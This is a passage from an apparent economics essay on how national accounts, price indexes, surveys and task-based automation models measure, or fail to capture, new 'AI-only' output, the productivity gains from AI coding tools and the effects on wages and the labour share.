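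New work is harder to measure in the national accounts. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a pre-meeting briefing on the other person, which costs a few cents in tokens. If the briefing leads a client to start a project that would not otherwise have happened, GDP includes the client's spending. If it leads the client to move a contract from a rival, GDP may not change. If it only makes the meeting go better, nobody records the benefit.

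The accounts can still record the benefit as higher productivity. In *Review of “Making AI Count”* (2025), the economist Carol Corrado notes that total factor productivity will capture the cost savings from AI in each industry, as it did for earlier technologies. The furniture maker, for example, produces the same furniture with $9,990 less of purchased inputs. Coyle and Poquiz reply, in effect, that a rise in productivity does not show what caused it. Both points are correct, but productivity statistics would still miss a benefit that affects nobody's costs or sales.

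### When the price index is wrong

In many services, the deflator tracks the price of an hour of work instead of the price of the service the client receives. Suppose a firm of advisers sells 10,000 hours at $100 each, for $1 million. AI then lets it serve twice as many clients in the same hours, which halves each client's bill. If statisticians deflate by the hourly fee, they find no change in price or output, although the firm has served twice as many clients.

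SemiAnalysis argues that official price figures for legal services work much like this. The consumer price index for legal services has risen 4.6-fold since 1987, or about 4% a year, with no allowance for greater productivity. SemiAnalysis also expects average fees to rise when AI takes over the simplest documents. Suppose a law office sells 100 wills at $150 and ten trusts at $1,500. If clients start writing their own wills with AI, the office's revenue halves to $15,000, but its average fee rises from $273 to $1,500. Deflating revenue by the average fee would show a 91% fall in output.

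Statisticians normally avoid that mistake by following the price of the same document over time. The trusts still cost $1,500, so statisticians would record a 50% fall in output, which is right for the law office. But that figure leaves out the wills that households now get from AI, since no lawyer sold them.

Statisticians treat a will written by AI as a new product with no earlier price, so they start tracking its price only after the first sale. If it costs $0.50 in each of the first two months, they record no change. The price index therefore omits the fall from the $150 that a will used to cost, and 100 wills that used to count as $15,000 of consumption now count as $50.

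If statisticians treated the two kinds of will as one product, their figures would include the price fall, but they would also have to value the AI-only wills. Suppose households now write 1,100 wills, 1,000 of which nobody would have bought for $150. Valued at the old price, these 1,000 would add $150,000 to real consumption, which is too much. Valued at the new price, they would add only $500. American statisticians use an index that averages growth measured at old prices with growth measured at new ones. In a large economy, it would value each extra will at about $75. This is right if demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, and too high if most people want a will only when it is nearly free.

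Existing products are also hard to measure. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the price index that BEA uses to deflate household spending on software includes flash drives and blank media, which the spending category leaves out. The index also has no explicit adjustment for quality. If a $20 chatbot becomes twice as useful and its price stays at $20, an index without such an adjustment shows no price change. Software companies also keep changing how they charge, which makes it harder to compare prices for the same product over time.

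### When cheaper production looks like less investment

Valuing in-house assets at cost causes a different error. Suppose a company's programmers make 10 internal tools a year for $100,000 each. With AI, they make 50 a year for $5,000 each. Recorded investment falls from $1 million to $250,000, even though the company makes five times as many tools. A deflator based on programmers' pay does not correct this, because their pay has not fallen.

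Forty of the 50 tools are AI-only, so counting each as worth $100,000 would also be wrong. But their cost is a poor measure of their value. The Microsoft developer with the backlog of portal updates wrote the script in an hour. If the company treated the script as a lasting asset, the script would enter the accounts at about $60 in wages plus the cost of the AI, whether it was worth $1,000 or $1 million.

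SemiAnalysis sees an early sign of new dark output in software. Computing and mathematical work accounts for 37% of tokens in an Anthropic dataset, yet software's contribution to GDP has not risen above its earlier trend. This is weak evidence of new work because GDP statistics value software at cost. If programmers used AI to make the same software more cheaply, recorded investment could also stay flat or fall.

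Brookings' *Counting AI* describes a similar problem after an asset is built. If a company adjusts a model so that it does twice as much useful work for the same cost, real investment does not change. The accounts also treat much of the spending that makes AI useful, such as building prompt libraries and redesigning jobs, as an ordinary running cost rather than as investment.

### The 2025 rules

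National accountants follow an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, and its 2025 edition covers AI explicitly. The IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, a set of slides, lists AI as a subcategory of computer software. Data also become an asset, in the same category as databases. Statisticians should value AI and data at market prices when a firm buys them and at cost when it makes them for itself.

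The new category should show how much firms invest in AI, but an AI-only tool that costs $60 to make will still count as $60. Corrado considers the category "next to useless" because it is hard to separate AI from existing products that now include it, such as Google Search. She would rather measure the production and use of all software and infer AI's effect from that. But software has many other uses, and some of the growth she attributes to AI dates from 2017, years before chatbots became popular.

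Coyle and Poquiz want more detailed evidence about how work is changing. They propose asking workers which tasks they do and which tools they use, recording how long production takes, and using benchmarks and customer ratings to adjust prices for quality. For public services, they would measure results, such as better diagnoses, instead of the number of appointments. Corrado supports much of this and would add statistics on what firms do internally, such as marketing or transport. She also puts more weight than they do on knowing which industries use software as an asset.

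The questions about tasks look the most useful for measuring AI-only output. A firm's AI bill cannot show whether it bought old or new work, but a survey that finds people doing tasks nobody did in the baseline year gives direct evidence of new work. Brookings proposes a faster measure, an index of AI use built from the token counts that AI companies already keep. It would show where AI use is growing but not how valuable the output is, since a million tokens can produce a valuable contract or a report that nobody reads.

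### Cloud AI as unrecorded capital

Most firms that use AI pay a provider such as OpenAI or Google for access to a model that runs in a remote data centre. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft from April, that these payments are rent for capital. They call the part of the provider's equipment and software that a customer uses "shadow capital", because it does not appear among the customer's assets.

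Suppose a retailer has $1,000 left after paying for goods and other supplies, and spends $600 of that on wages. If the retailer owns its AI system, its value added is $1,000 and its labour share is 60%. If it rents the same system for $100, its value added is $900 and its labour share is 67%. The other $100 is counted in the AI provider's value added, so GDP is the same either way. But when the retailer rents, it appears to depend more on workers than it does, and the AI industry appears to hold capital that is in fact used in retail.

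GDP can be too low when a firm uses cloud services to make a lasting asset. Say a bank pays $100,000 for computing to train a fraud detector that it will use for five years. Statisticians should count the detector as a $100,000 investment. If they see only a cloud bill, they deduct the payment from the bank's value added as a running cost, and GDP is $100,000 too low.

The 2025 rules solve part of the problem. Bontadini and colleagues explain that a software licence of a year or more now counts as the user's asset, even if it runs in the cloud. So does dedicated hardware on a long contract, if the user bears the risks of operating it. Pay-per-use access, which is how firms buy much of their AI, does not qualify. If a firm spends $2,400 on a two-year licence, the purchase is an investment that adds to GDP, but if it spends the same amount on pay-per-use access, the purchase is an input that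 does not.

Bontadini and colleagues added cloud payments back to the capital income of industries outside software. This narrowed the gap in digital capital between those industries and software producers, which suggests that technology has spread further than official figures show. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud services such as file storage, so how much of this is AI is unknown.

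### A price index for AI

In the same draft, Bontadini and colleagues build a price index for AI from 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. They start with each model's price per million tokens, averaging the prices for the text it reads and the text it writes. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $45 at launch. They then divide each model's price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and fit a trend to 19 of the models.

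The price per token fell by 24.5% a year, and the price adjusted for capability fell by 38.5% a year. The estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few models. The 95% interval for the annual fall in the adjusted price is 14% to 56%.

The official deflator for American software investment has moved much less. FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, which republishes BEA's figures, shows that it fell 3.2% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The quarterly changes in FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* imply that it fell about 3.6% over the year to early 2026.

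AI is still too small a share of software for the difference to matter much. Bontadini and colleagues put AI software and services at 6% of the global software market in 2025. If American software investment had the same mix, and the official index treated AI like other software, using their index for the AI part would make the overall index fall by about 5% a year instead of about 3%. They project that the AI share will reach 79% by 2035, when the error would be very large.

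The 38.5% should not be used directly in a deflator, though, because it depends on an arbitrary scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on Epoch AI's scale and GPT-5 scores 150, so dividing price by score treats GPT-5 as 15% better. Subtracting 100 from every score would preserve the models' order and the gaps between them, but GPT-5 would then count as 67% better and the adjusted price would fall much faster. A deflator requires a measure of how much more useful work a model does, which the test scores do not provide.

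The price per token also overstates the fall in the price of an answer if a newer model writes more tokens to answer the same question. But buyers who do not need the best model have seen much larger price falls. DeepSeek R1, which scored 128, cost $1.37 per million tokens in January 2025, 97% less than GPT-4 had cost 22 months earlier. Bontadini and colleagues left R1 out of the trend because they saw its price as a one-off attempt to enter the market.

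For total GDP, a better deflator would matter mostly for AI that households, investors or foreigners buy. When firms use AI as an input, errors in its measured price roughly cancel in the total. If the price index misses a price fall, it understates the AI company's real output, but it also understates how much AI the company's customers used, and so overstates their real value added.

### What the agencies did in 2026

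Statistical agencies have begun work on measuring AI, mostly the industry that produces it. In June, BEA's director announced that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy later in the year, covering activities such as building data centres, developing algorithms and using energy (Arora 2026). Measuring these activities is difficult because the official product categories mix AI with other goods and services, as Highfill and colleagues explain. BEA may have to buy data from private companies, as it already does for quality-adjusted cloud prices.

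BEA's accounts have no separate entry for AI, so its economists have looked for AI's effects indirectly. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels found that AI was associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, though the results were less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, April 2026) also linked greater use of AI to lower prices for buyers. The lower prices suggest that some of the gains reach the accounts, at least for products that official price indexes track well.

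The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official productivity figures, still captures AI use only implicitly, through its measure of the software that firms use (Janocha Redmond, 2026, *AI and the rise of software investment*). Federal Reserve economists can now see AI companies in the data, and report that firms producing AI models account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

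Britain is at an earlier stage. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, published by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in September, sets out a plan for an AI account to accompany the main figures. The ONS has chosen the product categories it considers relevant but has not yet settled questions such as how to define AI and which country owns it. British GDP still follows the 2008 rulebook, which does not mention AI.

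## How much of today's AI use is new work

National accounts cannot separate new work from old, so the evidence comes from asking people what they would have done without AI and from examining what they produce with it. Most of this evidence is about people who write software, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools it studies.

### Anthropic's 27%

The estimate that 27% of Claude-assisted work was new comes from Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, asked what percentage of their work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". They chose one of five equal ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

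These bands are too wide to support a figure as exact as 27%. If the researchers used the midpoint of each band, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, and someone who did no new work would have counted as 10%. The question also leaves open whether to measure by time or by number of tasks. An engineer who spent nine days on one large feature and a tenth day on five small tools that nobody else would have built could answer 10% by time or 83% by tasks.

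The question also sets no deadline, which may matter more. When Anthropic's engineering teams adopted Claude Code, each engineer merged 67% more pull requests a day, or 167 for every 100 before. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, and 27% of that counted as new, so new work would be about 16% of the total, or 27 of the 167 pull requests. The engineers could not have finished the other 40 additional pull requests at their old pace, but apparently thought somebody would get to them eventually. If the question had set a deadline, those 40 might have counted as new work too, raising the share from 16% to 40% of all pull requests. The comparison is rough, since pull requests vary in size and may have become smaller.

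Respondents also had reasons to give favorable answers. The questionnaire began by asking for their names, and about half had volunteered after seeing a post on an internal channel. This could bias the 27% in either direction, because an enthusiast might exaggerate how much new work Claude makes possible or how much of the core work it does.

Some of the new work was minor. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small irritations that people usually put off. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a much larger job in April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years.

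### Eight pull requests

METR examined particular pieces of work instead of asking for an overall percentage. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. To check the estimates, METR also asked staff about some of the work. One person reported that they would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

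One person's eight pull requests are very little evidence. Even if they were a random sample of that person's work, the true share could plausibly be anything from about 17% to 74%. But if the share is near half, much of the apparent time saving is on work the person would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a set of tasks would take 40 hours by hand and takes 10 with AI, an apparent saving of 30 hours. If the person would have skipped 47% of the 40 hours of work without AI, and AI speeds up everything equally, it saves only about 16 hours on work they would have done anyway.

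METR found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times across the seven staff and treats these as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR cautions that the extra tasks people do with parallel agents may be worth less.

METR told the model to ignore time spent configuring agents and managing their sessions. Nobody would do this work without AI, but it is overhead from using AI and not part of the output. Anthropic's question does not exclude this time, so an engineer who spends a morning writing instructions for agents could reasonably report it as work that would not have happened otherwise.

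### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and addressed new work indirectly. The median gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4-fold to twofold in value, a difference that Cadillac tasks would help to explain.

METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed. If people answer the same question about value inconsistently, some of the gap between speed and value may also be error.

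METR had expected a wider gap. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. That researcher is 3.9 times as fast overall, even if AI helps with nothing else and the website hardly matters.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew that developers had overestimated AI's help in the past, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

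The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. Like the surveys of chatbot users, the answers also omit AI's value to employers and don't distinguish new work from old. In 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed tech workers, who expected only a modest fall in productivity if they lost access to language models. Half of them used the models for two hours a week or less.

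### Wider surveys and usage data

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) is a much larger study that covers more occupations, using open-ended interviews with Claude users. Among those who mentioned an effect on their productivity, 48% described being able to do new tasks and 40% described working faster. These percentages count people rather than the amount of work, and they depend on what people happened to bring up.

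A task can also be new to a person without being new to the economy. If a shopkeeper uses AI to build a website and would otherwise have paid a designer, AI has replaced the designer's work. The music application that one landscaper was building, by contrast, may well be AI-only output. New output can also be mistaken for a cost saving. One user remarked that hiring a social media manager would be over budget. Anthropic gives this as an example of a cost saving, but the social media posts are AI-only if the user would otherwise have gone without them.

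Other surveys focus on existing tasks. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much, but the question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic (2026) also asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their existing work AI could do by itself. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of it within a year. This measures exposure, the share of existing tasks that AI could perform, and leaves out anything people have begun doing because of AI.

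Usage records also don't show whether the work is new. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates what the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. When a lawyer has Claude write a script that finds missing clauses in contracts, this method values the script at a programmer's fee, even if the law firm would not have hired a programmer. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. People may have started new kinds of work, or they may have moved old work to Claude.

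The 26 percent figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes how much of the work Claude leads, but doesn't show whether anyone would have done that work without Claude. OpenAI's data on how long Codex jobs would take a person have the same limitation.

### Forty-five times as much code

Code volume can be measured without relying on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing, puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times.

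Measured in lines of code, almost all of this is new work. If an engineer who used to write one unit of code now produces 45, at most one of those units replaces what the engineer would have written without AI. The same staff could not have written the other 44, or about 98% of the total. Anthropic might have hired more engineers without AI, but not 45 times as many. The 98% is far above the 27% that staff reported a year earlier, partly because AI improved in between and partly because lines of code are a very different unit from "work".

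The value of the code is much harder to establish. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's July note on the eightfold figure, assumes that a researcher's output is code^β × other work^(1 − β), where β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If other work stays the same and code grows by a factor of M, output grows by a factor of M^β. If coding was half the job, eight times as much code multiplies output by 2.83, and 45 times as much multiplies it by 6.7.

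A gain of 6.7 looks too high. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI progress rises with the researchers' gain to the power 0.55, because progress also depends on computing power. By that formula, a gain of 6.7 would make Anthropic's progress nearly three times as fast. Yet the company said in its filing that it might soon reach its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress with future models, not current ones. Kwa treats the threshold as a doubling, which would take a researcher gain of about 3.5. If all this is right, the true gain is below 3.5.

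At least one of the formula's assumptions must then be wrong. Coding may have been less than half the job. If it was a third, 45 times the code gives a 3.6-fold gain. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and he is unsure of it.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. For eight times the code this hardly matters, by a mathematical coincidence that Kwa points out. Applying his more general model to 45 times the code shows that it now matters a great deal:

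| Elasticity | Gain from 8 times the code | Gain from 45 times the code | Time spent coding at 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 96% |

An elasticity of 0.5 would bring the gain close to 3.5, but only if engineers coded about 550 times as fast as before and spent 4% of their time coding. Anthropic could test this by publishing how its engineers spend their time.

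The weakest assumption is probably that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If coding is half the job, a gain of 3.5 requires the average line to be worth about 27% of an old one. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The filing gives another reason for doubt. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions in September. If it also wrote just over 90% of the lines, the rest would be more than four times what an engineer produced in 2024, and people are unlikely to have typed that much. Anthropic has said that in an earlier count, the lines not attributed to Claude included automatically generated code.

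AI also tends to write longer code. Kwa's rough central estimate is that developers in METR's early-2025 trial added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the 45 by 1.83 to adjust for this lowers the gain only from 6.7 to 5. Kwa also argues that longer code cannot explain much of the earlier rise from 2.5 to 8 times, because AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began. The same reasoning applies to the jump from 8 to 45.

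A better explanation is code that works but barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He estimates that such code is worth at least 4% as much as the code people would write by hand, because AI makes most people less than 25 times as fast at writing it and they could have spent the same hour on their core work. If 8 of every 45 lines are worth as much as before and the other 37 are worth 4% as much, the code is worth about 9.5 times the 2024 level and the gain is 3.1. In that case, more than five times as much code as in the spring would have raised the gain by less than a tenth.

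Kwa's colleague Nate Rush doubted even the spring estimate. He suggested that, after discounting wordy and low-value code, an eightfold rise in code could amount to about 2.5 times as much real code, which is a gain of only 1.6 by Kwa's formula.

### Experiments that could separate new work from old

In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This difference in completion made speed hard to measure, but it is what a researcher counting new work should record.

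Suppose people list 200 tasks and a random draw allows AI for half of them. After three months, they have finished 90 of the 100 tasks with AI and 60 of the 100 without it. About 30 of the 90, or a third, are AI-only at that deadline. If the count without AI reaches 75 by the end of the year and the count with AI stays at 90, the AI-only share falls to a sixth, because for about 15 of those 30 tasks AI only made the work happen sooner.

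This works only if people list the tasks they would hate to do by hand, and many of METR's developers left those out. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps higher pay. It had cut the rate from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second.

Randomly assigning AI access task by task can also exaggerate how much work is new. A developer allowed to use AI on only one of two tasks may do that one first and never reach the other, even though they would have done it if AI did not exist. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning access to whole teams. Before introducing a tool, it would ask every team for its plans for the next six months, then give access to a randomly chosen half of the teams.

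Teams always do some work they did not plan, and the teams without AI would show how much to expect. Suppose the teams without AI finish 80 planned tasks and 20 unplanned ones, while the teams with AI finish 100 and 80. AI has then led to 20 more planned tasks being finished on time and about 60 extra unplanned tasks. The extra unplanned tasks are the most likely to be new work. However, a company needs many teams to get a precise result. METR also expects more people to refuse to take part if they might lose AI for all their work.

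Once everyone has access, a company could vary the price at random, for example charging some teams' budgets $2 for each AI report and others $20. If teams order 1,000 reports at $2 but only 100 at $20, about 900 are worth between $2 and $20 each. Cunningham's proposed delays would do the same with time instead of money. But the company would have to charge the human price to find out which reports people would have bought from a human, and few companies would agree to that.

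METR also proposes taking AI away from some survey respondents for a month, so that they have a reason to think hard about what it is worth to them, and asking employers the same question. Researchers could compare what people produce during that month with what they produced before. But people who know they will get AI back may postpone the tasks that suit it, and those tasks would then look like work nobody would do by hand. Researchers would need a longer withdrawal to see which tasks people eventually do themselves.

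## Automation models with tasks only machines can do

Surveys and experiments can estimate how much AI work is new, but not how new work affects wages or the labour share. Economists study those effects with task models, which treat production as a list of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. Most of these models assume that people do every new task first. AI-only output does not fit that assumption, and a falling labour share has to be interpreted differently without it.

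### How the task model works

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard version. They number an economy's tasks from 1 to N, in order of how good people are at them compared with machines. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, so machines do the tasks up to a threshold, I, and people do the rest. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), which builds on their work, has the same threshold and lets each task use either labour or capital, but not both.

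If every task takes an equal share of spending, the labour share is simply the share of tasks that people do. The average wage is the labour share times output per worker:

w = (N − I)/N × Y/L

Here Y is output and L is the number of workers. A new technology can change the wage through three effects:

- **Displacement.** When machines take over a task, I rises and the labour share falls.
- **Reinstatement.** When a new task for people appears, N rises and I does not, so the labour share rises.
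- **Productivity.** When either change makes production cheaper, Y rises, and firms want more of every task, including the ones people do.

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks, so the labour share is 60%. Automating 10 of their tasks cuts it to 50%. Wages then rise only if output grows by more than 20%, because 50% of 120 is the same as 60% of 100. To restore the labour share, the economy would need 25 new tasks for people, who would then do 75 of 125 tasks.

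Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, set out a more general version with many kinds of worker. They assume that firms prefer to give each new task to workers. They note that new tasks could also go to capital, but leave this out "to simplify the exposition". Their full model also assumes that, for each task, there is some group of workers who could do it. They relax this assumption only in a special case, in which machines alone can do some of the existing tasks.

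The assumption that new tasks go to people is reasonable for jobs such as programming, which new technology created and people then did. Recent economic models of AI have kept it. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the new tasks are jobs such as overseeing AI, writing prompts and checking results, along with new activities that need workers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no such tasks appear and at about 60% if they fully offset automation. Neither scenario includes new tasks that go to machines.

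If new tasks go to both people and machines, the labour share rises only when people get a larger share of the new tasks than they have of the old ones. If people do 60 of 100 existing tasks, they would need to get more than 12 of the next 20. A technology could therefore create a lot of work for people and still lower the labour share.

### Setting human productivity to zero

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give capital and labour separate productivities at every task. The output of task i is

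Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ × Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ × Lᵢ

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms use on the task, and the two ψ terms are what one unit of each produces. If capital rents for r and labour costs w, firms use capital whenever ψₖᵢ/r is at least as large as ψₗᵢ/w. In other words, they compare output per dollar.

Suppose a machine translates 1,000 pages an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, while a person translates two pages an hour and earns $30 an hour. Each page costs $0.002 by machine and $15 by a person, but firms would go back to using people if wages fell far enough. Now suppose the task is to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and a person's productivity is zero. Firms would then use the machine however low wages fell.

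People could produce most AI-only output, but at a cost nobody would pay. To represent such output, a model must also include the task's value. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a new task is worth adding only if it costs less than the final good it helps to make. One can apply this cost limit to machines. If a machine's cost is below the limit and a person's is above it, the output is AI-only. If both are below it and the machine is cheaper, the machine has replaced a person.

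Jones and Tonetti rule out a zero by assuming that all productivities are positive. This matters because they treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that no amount of one task can make up for having none of another. If the retinal task had been on the list in 1990, when neither people nor machines could do it, the model economy would have produced nothing. So a machine-only task can join the list only once a machine can do it.

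Their list of tasks, however, has a fixed length. They acknowledge that some tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist, and deal with this by treating new methods as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In the model, adding a procedure has the same effect as raising the productivity of capital or labour at the task.

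This works well for tractors, but less well for AI that finds pancreatic cancer before a tumour is visible. If the task is "diagnose illness", the AI is a new way to do something doctors have always done. The model treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task, so it assigns the whole task to whichever is cheaper, and either the AI takes over diagnosis or nobody uses it. To represent doctors diagnosing as before while the AI finds cancers they would have missed, one has to split diagnosis into smaller tasks and add a new one.

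### Whether a new task adds anything

Adding a task to Jones and Tonetti's model creates another difficulty, which they point out: it can easily reduce output. Suppose making a final good takes two tasks, and the economy produces 50 units of each. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, and if the tasks have equal weights, output is then

1 ÷ (1/50 + 1/50) = 25

Now a machine starts producing 100 units of a third task. Output becomes 1 ÷ (1/50 + 1/50 + 1/100), or 20. It has fallen by a fifth, although the economy still makes everything it made before. Even an unlimited amount of the third task would only bring output back to 25.

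At the same elasticity, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula multiplies these results by the square of the number of tasks. Output is then 4 × 25 = 100 with two tasks and 9 × 20 = 180 with three, a rise of 80%.

The same machine doing the same work therefore raises output by 80% or cuts it by 20%, depending on how an economist writes the formula, so neither number is evidence about AI. Economists have to estimate the value of a new task from evidence outside the model, such as what buyers would pay for the result or what happens after they get it.

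Jones and Tonetti also tried an extended version of their model, in which people value a wider variety of goods and new goods can require tasks that did not exist before. They found that it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, so they kept the simpler version. But a machine-only task would fit more naturally in the extended version, because a new good would count as a gain there.

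### The same labour share with and without displacement

In the earlier example, people do 60 of 100 tasks, and every task takes an equal share of spending. Adding 20 tasks that only machines can do, without automating any existing ones, leaves people with 60 of 120 tasks, so the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Automating 10 of people's tasks had the same effect. In both cases, wages rise only if output grows by more than 20%.

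Whether output grows that much depends largely on how easily firms can get more machines. Suppose the economy starts with 60 workers and 40 machines, which all cost the same, and each produces one unit of one task. In any task that is new or newly automated, a machine produces two units. Acemoglu and colleagues' formula then gives these results:

| Change | Number of machines | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
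| Machines take over 10 tasks from people | Stays at 40 | +5% | −12% |
| Machines start 20 new tasks | Stays at 40 | +10% | −8% |
| Machines take over 10 tasks from people | Rises to 69 | +38% | +15% |
| Machines start 20 new tasks | Rises to 76 | +51% | +26% |

The labour share is 50% in every row, yet wages fall by 12% in one and rise by 26% in another. In the second row, wages fall although no worker loses a task. The 40 machines must now cover 60 tasks, so the tasks they were already doing get fewer machines. Workers are worth less to a firm when the machine tasks that complement theirs have too few machines. Jones and Tonetti describe a similar "capital depletion" effect for ordinary automation.

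In the last two rows, firms can rent as many machines as they like at a constant price. A cheap new task then lowers the cost of the final good below its price, so firms expand and compete for workers. Because the price of machines cannot rise, wages must rise until the gap closes. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when capital is available at a constant price, any technology that raises total factor productivity also raises the average wage. The result holds whether the technology automates old tasks or adds new ones, but it requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale.

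*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) makes the same assumption about capital by modelling a small country that rents it at a price set on world markets. That assumption is too generous for the whole world, which cannot rent AI chips from anywhere else. But the number of chips is not fixed, so the likely outcome lies between the top and bottom halves of the table. A shortage of chips would make machine-only tasks worse for workers, because these new tasks would compete for chips with AI that helps people do their jobs.

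A falling labour share therefore can't by itself show that machines have displaced anyone. Comparing groups of workers is more informative, because displacing one group changes its wages relative to the other's, while adding machine-only tasks does not. Suppose that, of the 60 human tasks, clerks do 20 and carers do 40, and neither group can do the other's work. If machines take over 10 of the clerks' tasks, the clerks' share of income falls from 20% to 10%, and output would have to double to keep their wages the same. The carers keep their 40% and gain from any growth in output. If machines instead start doing 20 new tasks, both groups' shares fall by a sixth, to 16.7% for the clerks and 33.3% for the carers.

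Acemoglu and colleagues use comparisons of this kind to measure displacement. They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as age and gender, and found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016, its relative wages fell by 12%. Anything that affects all groups equally goes into the constant term, so the method can detect displacement even in an economy with many machine-only tasks, but it cannot show how many such tasks exist.

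Machine-only tasks may not affect all workers equally. A marketplace that translates its whole catalogue overnight may hire more warehouse staff but no additional clerks. Researchers would then need direct evidence of which tasks clerks used to do and which they do now.

### When cheap tasks take little spending

The equal shares of spending in these examples amount to an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. The true figure is probably lower. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 partly because studies of capital and labour typically find a value of about 0.5, and in a revised version of their paper they describe the elasticity as substantially below one.

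They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one had in the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for other things, computers should be taking a growing share of income. Their share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing has become so cheap that the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it, even while using vastly more.

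The same thing could happen with machine-only tasks. Take the 20 new tasks again, with an elasticity of 0.5 and as many machines as firms want at a constant price. The labour share now depends on how much the new tasks cost:

| Cost of a new task, relative to the final good | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 16% | 60% |
| 1% | 65% |

Below 16%, the labour share is higher than it was before the new tasks arrived, because so little is spent on the new tasks that more is left for the tasks people do. The economy could then be producing a huge amount of AI-only output while the labour share rose, and someone using the labour share to detect that output would conclude that there was none.

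These figures again use Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, which counts a cheap new task as a gain. But the same pattern in spending could arise even if the new output had little value, like much of the arithmetic that computers do.

### Models in which people are always involved

Economists have represented new work in other ways, usually by having AI and people do it together. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) draws three nested areas. The smallest contains human tasks that machines could automate, the next contains all the tasks humans can do, and the largest adds new tasks humans can do with the help of machines. Brynjolfsson illustrates the value of new tasks by imagining an inventor who automates everything the ancient Greeks did. The Greeks would have unlimited pots and carts and plenty of leisure, but their living standards would be far below ours, because most of the value created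 since then has come from goods they never had.

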